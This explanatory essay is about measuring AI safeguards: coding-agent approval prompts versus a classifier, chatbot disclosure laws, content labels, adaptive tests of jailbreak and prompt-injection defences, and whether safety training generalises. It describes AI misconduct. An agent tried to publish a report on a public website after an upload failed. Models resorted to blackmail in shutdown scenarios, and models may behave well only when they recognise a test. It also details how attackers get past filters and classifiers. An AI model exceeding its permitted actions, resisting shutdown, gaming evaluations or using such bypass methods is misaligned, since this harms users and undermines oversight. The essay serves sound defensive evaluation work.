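Coding agents write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the commands if that share were harmless.

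A seeded test gives better evidence. The evaluator plants known dangerous cases in ordinary work and counts how many of them people catch. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. The command was only displayed text, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the developer.

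The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
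| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company already uses the classifier, adding human approval would increase the number of these commands it catches from 937 to 943, a gain of 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 0.2 to 1.2). Adding the classifier to existing human approval would gain 76 percentage points.

Human approval was weakest on the commands that the classifier missed, where a second layer was most needed. The testers caught six of those 116 commands, but they would have caught about 16 if people and the classifier failed independently. A shortfall this large would occur by chance in fewer than one test in a hundred.

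This calculation assumes that people would review commands in the same way if a classifier handled most of them. Someone who sees three doubtful commands a day may read them more carefully than someone who sees two hundred. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, but Anthropic's experiment did not test people in that situation.

The testers' attention seems to have declined. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic could separate these explanations by randomizing when each tester saw the planted command, but it doesn't say whether it did. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands, so showing them fewer prompts would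 not have made approval a strong protection.

### Judgement or random refusal

As with a filter that blocks at random, a catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, and Anthropic did not publish one for the testers. Its real users refuse 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, they were more than four times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one, which would show some judgement. After 50 prompts, the gap between the two refusal rates would shrink to two percentage points, and the prompts would be close to a placebo. This is only a rough guide, because the 3% comes from different people doing different work.

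Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured how often people block an agent's excessive actions and how often they block necessary ones. In the study, 113 US residents from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond the agent's task. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones and only 5.9% of the necessary ones. People can therefore use some judgement when answering approval prompts, at least when there are 18 prompts, written in plain language, about familiar things.

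Another group in the same study wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, mostly because they chose "ask" and then approved the action when prompted. They felt no less in control than the people who approved everything individually. Late recruits all went into this group, so the comparison is not fully randomised. A survey of how safe or in control users feel could easily miss a difference of this size.

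Anthropic's testers also had nothing at stake, because they worked in an environment built for the study, where a deleted database would have belonged to nobody. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed 115, and found that people consider the agent's environment when they grant permission. Approving a destructive command on a disposable machine can be sensible.

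Developers may be more careful with their own projects, but in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 64% of 203 surveyed developers who use coding agents said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers of safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than others did for six of the seven kinds of action in the survey. These results are volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, so they cannot replace a seeded test on real projects.

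Finally, Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published the test in the announcement that the classifier would replace approval prompts by default. The numbers may well be right, but whoever picks the commands strongly influences both catch rates, just as the choice of phishing email determined the click rate at UC San Diego Health. A more convincing repeat would have outsiders pick the commands, include harmless commands that look alarming, and recruit developers working on their own code. It could also include a neutral pause as a sham control.

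### The classifier's own mistakes

Planting clearly dangerous commands favours the classifier in one respect. A developer's main advantage over any classifier is knowing what the developer actually wanted, and nobody needs that knowledge to see that a plainly destructive command is a bad idea. The classifier has done much worse when the user's intention is unclear:

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
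|---|---|---|
| Commands planted for the paid testers | 11% | not reported |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's wishes | 17% | 0.4%, in a separate sample of 10,000 |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | not applicable |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The second and third rows come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. The 17% is about nine missed actions out of 52, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic chose actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so the sample leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up some proposed changes as permission to overwrite their history.

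The last row is from an independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the scope or the risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. More than a third of them never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check. With those included, auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions.

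Even among the 160 actions that the classifier reviewed, it blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones. On these tasks it was no better than a filter that blocks at random. Ji and colleagues stress that ambiguous tasks are not typical of ordinary use, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier after outside testers attacked it. The test included no human reviewers, so it doesn't show that people would do better.

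Anthropic wrote in March that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. That is compatible with the August result, which compares the classifier with testers who represent people who click through prompts. According to the August announcement, 25% of interactive sessions started with no check at all. The classifier is most clearly an improvement for the users in those sessions.

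### Why the flagged sessions are weak evidence

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

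Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In March, Anthropic had advised against replacing careful human review with auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed this advice kept their riskiest work under manual approval. Manual approval would then have the worse record even if both modes were equally good at preventing mistakes.

Looking only at flagged sessions can also make one mode seem safer than another when they are equally safe. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which ended in serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%. The denominator should be all sessions in each mode, but Anthropic didn't publish those totals.

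Anthropic could have solved both problems by giving the new default to a random half of accounts a month before the rest and comparing harm across all sessions in both groups. This comparison is harder now because most people who still use manual approval have deliberately chosen it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode had become the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November.

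### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

AI companions are chatbots that people use as friends, partners or confidants. New York has regulated them since 5 November 2025. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires operators to notify users that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the beginning of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours while it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

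California passed a similar law in October 2025. It requires periodic notices that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human" (quoted in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, 2025). California's rules focus more narrowly on minors, according to Higley's *Ask the expert* (2026).

Anyone testing these notices has to get the wording right. Higley's article and Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* both describe New York's notice as stating that the chatbot cannot feel human emotion. That sentence appears in a separate New York State Senate bill but not in the section now in force, so a trial using this harsher wording would not test the current law.

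Supporters of the notices present them as a way to interrupt users, not to correct confusion. The New York lawmaker Alex Bores told BTPM, in *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), that people know they are talking to an AI but gradually start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts this process. The governor's announcement, reproduced in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, also describes the notices as a way to interrupt long sessions. If the interruption is what helps, a message that only suggests a break might work equally well.

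Some experiments support the idea that people's beliefs about a chatbot affect their attachment to it. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 people exchange personal questions and answers online with a partner. In the more intimate conversations, AI-written answers created more closeness than human ones, but only when they were labelled as human-written. This is a good reason to forbid chatbots from posing as people, but weaker evidence for reminding someone who has known for months that they are talking to a chatbot.

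The case against reminders comes mainly from Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media. In a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, they argued that mandatory reminders may be useless or even harmful. The paper does not report a trial.

UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a three-part argument by Laestadius and Campos-Castillo. First, people in relationships with chatbots become attached even though they already know their companion is not human. Second, many confide in a chatbot because a machine will not judge them or gossip, and confiding deepens attachment, so a reminder could strengthen the bond. Third, a lonely person may feel worse after reading that their only source of support is not a person, and the two fear that in extreme cases this could contribute to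 suicidal thoughts.

The first part has the best support, but it only makes an effect less likely, since people can know a fact and still benefit from a reminder. The other two parts are plausible predictions. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) indirectly supports the third. Users expressed more anxiety, grief and suicidal thoughts when companion apps suddenly removed or restricted features. But a pop-up is a much smaller disturbance than losing a companion's familiar behaviour. Other experts, including the American Psychological Association, still favour regular reminders, according to The State News's *AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand* (2026).

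The most relevant trial since then, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), tested a single disclosure. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults chatted with a bot that argued for a political position. One group saw no label, the second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and the third saw the label and the instructions telling the bot to persuade them.

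| Disclosure | Average shift towards the bot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| Label and the bot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The trial was large enough to rule out an effect of the plain label of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt about the bot. For this kind of conversation, the evidence supports calling the label a placebo rather than just untested. This is probably because 98% to 99% of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew they were talking to an AI. People learned something new from the bot's instructions, and that roughly halved the bot's influence.

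This result only partly supports the sceptics. Participants had one short conversation about politics, whereas the New York law concerns people who may talk to the same companion every night. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not repeat the notice or measure dependence or loneliness.

A trial among companion users could also settle a disagreement about when to show reminders. *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions* (Frei and Sparzynski, 2025) suggests that lawmakers consider limiting them to emotional or intimate conversations. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect that reminders could do the most harm in those conversations. An operator could randomly assign accounts to reminders at fixed intervals, reminders during emotional conversations, a neutral suggestion to take a break, or, where the law allows, no reminder. It would then measure hours of use, contact with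 other people, loneliness and distress.

Such a trial has to be large because the possible harm is uncommon. If 2% of users report severe distress in a given month and reminders raise this to 3%, an operator using the formula from the San Diego trial would need about 5,100 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting the increase. A large companion app could recruit that many easily, but a university laboratory could not. The operator should decide beforehand how much extra distress would make it stop the trial early.

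### Labels on AI-generated content

Content labels are meant to help people who don't know the source. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that their result doesn't cover images and posts in a social media feed, where viewers may learn something new from a label.

A label can help only if someone applies it. *AI Watermarking* (2026) compares laws and bills on labelling AI content. It counts 26 that require people who use AI tools to disclose it and 14 that require model providers to add the disclosure. Twenty-two mention no penalty. People who want to deceive have the strongest reason to leave a label off, so a platform could label most of its AI-generated content and still miss most of the fakes. Labels might then backfire if viewers come to assume that an unlabelled image is genuine.

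An evaluator can use another seeded test to measure how often labels appear where they matter. The evaluator would upload harmless AI-generated images to a platform, some unaltered and some cropped or stripped of their metadata, and count how many receive a label. The test needs the altered images because someone trying to deceive people would alter theirs too.

Measuring how many people notice a label is trickier than it looks. In the British trial, 97.8% of people who saw the plain label remembered it afterwards. But 29.5% of those who saw no label also remembered one. If people who overlook a label report it just as often, the share who really noticed is:

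(share who remember it − 0.295) / (1 − 0.295)

For the prominent label in the trial, the correction barely changes the result, which stays at about 97%. For a small label that 40% of viewers say they remember, the correction lowers the result to 15%. Surveys that don't include a group shown no label can therefore make a label that few viewers noticed look moderately successful.

Even a label that people notice may not change what they believe. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier work in which labeling written political messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. A reader who understands the label can still reasonably accept the argument, since AI-generated text can be true. A label on a fabricated photograph of an event should matter more, because the viewer's belief depends on thinking that a camera recorded the event. Evaluators therefore need to test the two uses separately.

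### From notice to harm

For any safeguard that works by informing people, an evaluator can trace five steps: the safeguard has to be shown, noticed, understood and acted on, and the action has to reduce harm. The share of harmful cases it prevents in this way is the product:

shown × noticed × understood × acted on × harm reduced

Each factor is the share of cases that pass that step, out of those that passed the previous one. A safeguard that achieves 80% at every step prevents only about 33% of the harm. If any step is at zero, the safeguard prevents none of it.

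| Step | Approval prompt | Chatbot reminder | Content label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | Share of dangerous actions that trigger a prompt | Share of users who get a reminder | Share of planted images that get a label |
| Noticed | Can the developer recall the command? | Do more users recall a reminder than in a group without one? | Do more viewers recall a label than in a group without one? |
| Understood | Can the developer say what the command would do? | Can the user explain what the reminder means? | Does the viewer know that "AI-generated" does not mean "false"? |
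| Acted on | Does the developer refuse dangerous commands more often than harmless ones? | Does the user take a break or contact a friend? | Does the viewer doubt or stop sharing a fake? |
| Harm reduced | Fewer leaks and lost files | Less dependence without more distress | Fewer people deceived |

The early steps are easy to check and often fail. Someone who talks to an AI companion for an hour every evening will see New York's opening notice but never its three-hour reminder. If the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start without any checks contain a proportional share of dangerous commands, and users in the other sessions refuse 13.6% of the dangerous commands there, as the testers did, then approval prompts stop only about 10% of all dangerous commands.

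Approval prompts from coding agents are particularly hard to understand. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the file contains. A developer could read that prompt carefully and still not know what the command will delete. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject plans for many reasons besides danger, but they evidently do read and object when they can judge what they are shown.

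After a developer refuses an agent's request, an evaluator should follow the session to its end and check whether the data leaked by another route. This last step is easy to forget because a refusal looks like a success. But the agent may respond by trying another route. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public website instead.

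A low product shows that the safeguard does not work as its designers intended and shows which step to repair. It does not prove that the safeguard is a placebo, because even an unread prompt may prevent some accidents by slowing people down.

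## Testing defences against attackers who adapt

In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, the planted dangerous commands stayed the same whether or not anybody caught them. A real attacker who fails will usually try again. Evaluators therefore need to know how a defence performs against people or programs that learn from their failures.

### Why fixed lists overstate protection

In a static test, the evaluator runs a fixed list of attacks, written without knowledge of the defence, and reports the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the defence, tries an attack and changes approach based on the result.

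Static tests are easy to run and still common. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced an index that includes a check of whether models' refusals hold under "common adversarial techniques". This makes models easy to compare, but developers can prepare for techniques that are already common. If they build a filter from published attacks and then test it on published attacks, they learn only how well it recognises those attacks.

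Static tests also tend to run each attack only once, although people retry blocked requests. A defence that stops 99% of attempts has a 63% chance of letting through at least one of 100 independent attempts, and an attacker who learns from each failed attempt should succeed more often.

An evaluator can use the difference between the two tests to detect a placebo. This takes four measurements, because each test has to run with and without the defence. For each test, the evaluator calculates:

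protection = 1 − (attack success rate with the defence ÷ attack success rate without it)

If protection is high in the static test and close to zero in the adaptive one, the defence blocks the attacks on the list and little else, so it is a placebo against attackers who adapt. The measurements without the defence are essential because persistent attackers also succeed more often against an undefended model.

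### What happened to image classifiers

Researchers first learned this with programs that recognise images. Small changes to a picture can make such a program mislabel it, and many teams published defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts how other researchers, notably between 2018 and 2020, kept breaking defences published at leading conferences with variants of simple, known attacks.

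Researchers responded with stricter norms. An evaluator should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, design the attack for that defence, and not artificially limit the attacker's computing power. The first norm has been a rule of cryptography since 1883. One type of defence did provide meaningful protection, but only against the kinds of attack used in training. It trained the classifier on new attacks that a program kept optimising against it during the training.

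Many researchers who later worked on language models went back to testing defences against fixed lists of attacks. Nasr and colleagues consider these researchers' adaptive testing worse than that of image researchers a decade earlier.

### Twelve defences, tested again

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate was above 90% for most of them.

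For the defences against prompt injection, the most informative results come from a set of 80 test cases in which an AI agent does office or travel tasks. The static test used one standard attack. In the adaptive test, a program had up to 800 tries per case, and the success rate is the share of cases in which it found a working attack. These are the results for six defences on the model Gemini 2.5 Pro:

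| Defence | Static success | Adaptive success | Median tries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change the text that the model receives. MELON runs the task twice and compares the agent's actions, and the other three are classifiers. MELON has the clearest gap, with 100% protection in the static test and 11% in the adaptive one. PIGuard keeps 29% protection in the adaptive test, so it is not a placebo on these cases, but an agent that uses it completes about half as many ordinary tasks.

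On another model, GPT-5 Mini, the standard attack never succeeded even without a defence, so any defence, including one that does nothing, would have had a perfect 0% attack success rate. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases both with and without PromptGuard.

The paper on one defence, Data Sentinel, reported almost no misses against some adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues later bypassed it in every case. A developer who reports an adaptive test may have used a weak attacker, so it helps to know who attacked the defence and how hard they tried.

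### The same comparison for agents

Two studies from 2026 repeated the comparison on agents. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) reports the average success rate of the most successful attack on each defence. On one model, this average rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones, and on a second model it rose by 11.5 points. The static figures cover 420 cases, but the adaptive ones cover only 40, which the researchers chose from cases where the model was vulnerable, so some of the rise may come from this choice.

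He and colleagues also built their own defence, which trains a model to check whether its next action follows from the user's task. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time. This is promising, and the training resembles what worked for image classifiers, because it used a program that kept producing varied new attacks. But the builders tested the defence themselves, as Data Sentinel's makers had.

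In November, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested agents that browse websites. Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, although the attacker had at most ten rounds per page. The researchers also ran the defences on an older published set of attack pages and on a new fixed set. The table gives attack success rates for one type of agent:

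| Defence | Older published pages | New fixed pages | Adaptive pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 89.3% | not tested |
| WARD-2B | 0% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| DeAction | 0% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| SnapGuard | 0% | 15.9% | 80.6% |

WARD-2B failed on unfamiliar pages even before anyone adapted them. Testing on unfamiliar pages is therefore an easy first check, and a defence that fails it does not need an adaptive test. SnapGuard would have passed that check, but largely because an incidental feature of the page layout set off its alarm. DeAction's modest protection is also doubtful, since it raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

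Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages. Its miss rate on these attacks fell to zero, but its false alarm rate on similar harmless pages rose from 1.1% to between 39% and 77%, depending on the type of agent, apparently because it had learned to flag pop-ups in general.

A perfect score can also mean that the attacks were too weak to test the defence. Anthropic reported that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode, the setting in which a classifier reviews Claude Code's actions. The testers had optimised these attacks against an older model. Without auto mode, the attacks succeeded against the newer models only 0.09% of the time, so the classifier had almost nothing to prevent.

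### Classifiers that took longer to break

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for help with weapons, have a better record. Testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on most or all questions in a dangerous field. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks by people but refused too many harmless requests. When the company announced a more practical version, it had tested that version only on synthetic attacks. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a public contest with rewards produced one universal jailbreak. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

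*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four later designs. Paid attackers tried to get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. An attack counted as a "serious break" if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Serious breaks | Attempts | Share of real requests refused | Relative computing cost |
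|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One check of the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap first check, then a thorough one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| The same, with a first check that reads the model's internal activity | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

About 1,736 hours of attacks on the final design produced one serious break, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak. The savings are large and certain, but the improvement in security is less certain because one break is very little data. The 95% confidence interval for the final design runs from about 0.01 to 2.8 breaks per 100,000 attempts, which includes the first design's rate of 1.9.

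The contest also missed universal jailbreaks for the third design, which outside experts found using automated tools and a great deal of effort. In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues) reported a fully automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. In May, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) put the attack's evasion rate at 92% to 100% on three protected Claude models, using 25 dangerous biology requests. The jailbroken models lost less than 5% of their ability.

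These classifiers take a lot of effort to break, which is a benefit, but they can be broken. The 1,736 hours are good evidence about human attackers at the end of 2025, but they were a poor guide to what a well-equipped team would do with a new method a few weeks later.

### Filters in ordinary program code

Some defences do not rely on a model's judgement. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets, including a database access code, in a chatbot's instructions. An automated attacker made ten attempts per round to extract them and learned from each round. One defence was a short piece of ordinary code that blocked any answer containing text from the instructions.

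The code filter, alone or combined with other defences, had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Five other defences each broke when used alone, after 39 to 277 rounds.

The scoring program, like the filter, looked only for exact matches. If the chatbot had leaked a secret in an altered form, the filter would have let it through and the scoring program would have recorded no leak. The count of zero leaks therefore shows that the filter ran as written, but not that the secrets stayed secret. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing. A better test would have a separate grader look for the secrets in any form.

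Code works best where a developer can define exactly what must not happen. For example, a developer can keep a password out of the model's instructions altogether, as Deep and colleagues recommend, so that the model cannot leak it. But nobody can list every sentence that would help someone make a virus. Another safeguard is to have an agent fix its plan before it reads any outside material. Nasr and colleagues left such agents out of their automated tests because the attacks would have failed by design in most cases. However, these agents can do fewer kinds of task.

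### Retesting with attacks the developer has not seen

After testers break a defence, the developer usually repairs it and wants to show that the repair works. Repeating the same attacks proves little, because the developer may have blocked only those. In a held-out retest, the testers use a second set of attacks that the developer never sees.

The safety company Apollo Research did this with the classifier behind auto mode. In a two-week pilot, it inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those that succeeded. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) reports that Anthropic implemented its recommendations. On the held-out set, the strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

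Anthropic says that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, a figure that combines the held-out attacks with those it had seen. If the held-out set also started at 12%, its new miss rate is:

0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88% ≈ 7.8%

Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks. But the same changes would have made the classifier worse if it had originally missed less than about 4% of attacks, because the newly missed attacks would have outnumbered the newly caught ones.

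Anthropic warns that the 7% miss rate does not apply to real use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. The announcement gives no false alarm rate for the strengthened classifier, and the WARD-2B example shows why that matters. A held-out retest is also a static test of the repaired version unless the attackers can adapt to it. Apollo plans to repeat such campaigns when developers release new versions.

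### Designing an adaptive test

The tester first has to decide what the attacker knows. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect the whole model, those who see its numerical scores and those who see only its answers. Against the defence MELON on the model Llama 3.3 70B, the automated search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked and in 95% when the attacker had full knowledge. A defence that depends on secrecy may work only until someone publishes a description of it. Denying attackers access to the product doesn't solve the problem either, because Zhang and colleagues found that attack pages developed against one agent still succeeded at least 80% of the time, on average, against two others.

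The result of a test can depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. After 25 rounds, the worst leak from one of the defences that Deep and colleagues tested was a fragment of its instructions, with a severity of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. By round 277, the severity had reached 0.95. They warn that tests shorter than 50 to 100 rounds overestimate protection, but two of the five defences they broke lasted more than 240 rounds, so even 100 would have been too few for those two. Testers should publish a curve of the attack success rate against the number of attempts, so that readers can find the rate for the number they expect from their own attackers.

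The choice between human and automated attacks depends partly on money. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 cases that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person always succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. But this compares many people with one program. The best individual who tried all 29 cases succeeded in 75%, and two others did worse than the program. Automated attacks have since improved and have beaten classifiers that withstood many hours of human effort, so a tester with enough money should use both.

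Testers also have to check that successful attacks are real. Automated attackers sometimes find ways to earn a high score without achieving the attack's aim, so Nasr and colleagues verified theirs by hand. When the target is an agent, the tester should check whether it completed the harmful action. On the older web pages, the unprotected agent tried to follow the attacker's instructions in 98.8% of runs but completed the harmful action in only 35.1%. A tester who compared the rate of attempts without a defence to the rate of completed actions with one would conclude that even a placebo had a large effect.

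The hardest decision is when to stop testing. If 15,000 independent attempts all fail, the usual 95% upper limit on the success rate is about one in 5,000. But that limit doesn't apply to an attacker who learns, because the attempts are not independent. In the tests by Deep and colleagues, defences that eventually broke did so suddenly after a long period with almost no leaks, so a quiet period is little evidence about the next hundred rounds. The tester should set the budget in advance, based on the resources of the attackers who matter, and if the defence holds, report that it survived that budget. If the defence breaks early, it is worth continuing with fresh attackers to find out whether the first one was lucky.

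### What a breakable defence is worth

Defenders of weak safeguards reply that most people who misuse AI are not experts, so a safeguard can be useful even if an expert could break it. Nasr and colleagues accept this for classifiers, which they call limited but useful because they stop some unsophisticated attacks. They tested whether attackers with large resources could break defences, and did not try to measure how hard that was.

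Evaluators can measure how hard a defence is to break by the time or money an attacker needs. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models, released six months apart, and the later one took 40 times as much expert time to jailbreak for biological misuse. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) says the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours. Reporting only an attack success rate of 100% for both models would have hidden this difference.

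Dollar costs are easier to compare. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, tested four leading models under identical conditions. Attacks broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each but failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

This kind of test can also refute the claim that a safeguard deters casual misuse. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting raised the median number of tries before an attack succeeded only from 13 to 14, so it neither stopped this attacker nor delayed it much. PIGuard raised the median to 46. These medians leave out cases where the search never succeeded, which can hide a defence's main benefit. On GPT-5 Mini with PIGuard, the median among successes was 82 tries, but the search failed in just over half of the cases. The median is more than 800 when those failures are included.

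To estimate how much harm a delay prevents, an evaluator also needs to know how long people persist. Suppose 1,000 people seek dangerous help from a chatbot, of whom 600 would give up within ten minutes and another 300 within seven hours. Raising the time needed to defeat the safeguards from ten minutes to seven hours would reduce the number who succeed from 400 to 100. If those 100 are also the people most able to cause serious harm, harm falls by much less than three-quarters.

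A company could estimate how long attackers persist by paying ordinary users to try to get a harmless but forbidden answer. It would switch the safeguard on for a random half of them and record when each person succeeds or gives up. Paid users may give up sooner or later than real attackers, so the comparison between the two halves is more reliable than the times themselves.

Testers should measure the first break of a defence separately from later ones. If an expert spends 30 hours on a universal jailbreak and then posts it online, the next person may need only a few minutes. The defence then stops deterring attackers until the developer blocks the published method. Testers should also measure how long a novice takes to reuse a known attack, and how quickly the developer detects and fixes the weakness.

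## Testing whether safety training works outside the test

Safety training can fail even when nobody attacks the model. After training, the model may score better on safety tests yet behave no better in ordinary use.

One possible reason is that the model has learned a narrow pattern. After training on thousands of stories in which an AI refuses to blackmail an executive, it may stop blackmailing executives but still falsify a safety report. Another is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that someone is testing it. Training may have made the model better at recognising tests, and it may behave well only when it recognises one.

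Both failures look the same from inside the test, as *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so an evaluator has to observe the model elsewhere:

| What the training did | Familiar kind of test | New kind of test | Situation the model takes for real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved conduct in general | Better | Better | Better |
| Taught a narrow pattern | Better | No better | No better |
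| Taught the model to recognise tests | Better | Better, if the model recognises it as a test | No better |

Evaluators can write new kinds of test fairly easily, but it is much harder to build a test that a model classifies as real use, or to find out whether the model has classified it that way.

### Training on the test and training on reasons

In 2025 Anthropic showed that AI models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios where engineers were about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to train models out of this behaviour. It mainly used older models, including Claude Sonnet 4, whose basic training had ended before Anthropic published the scenarios. Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option in 22% of cases, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

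The researchers then trained copies of the model on different data. They measured the amount in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

| Training data | Tokens | Unethical choices afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas like those in the test, with good choices | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good choices and more ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
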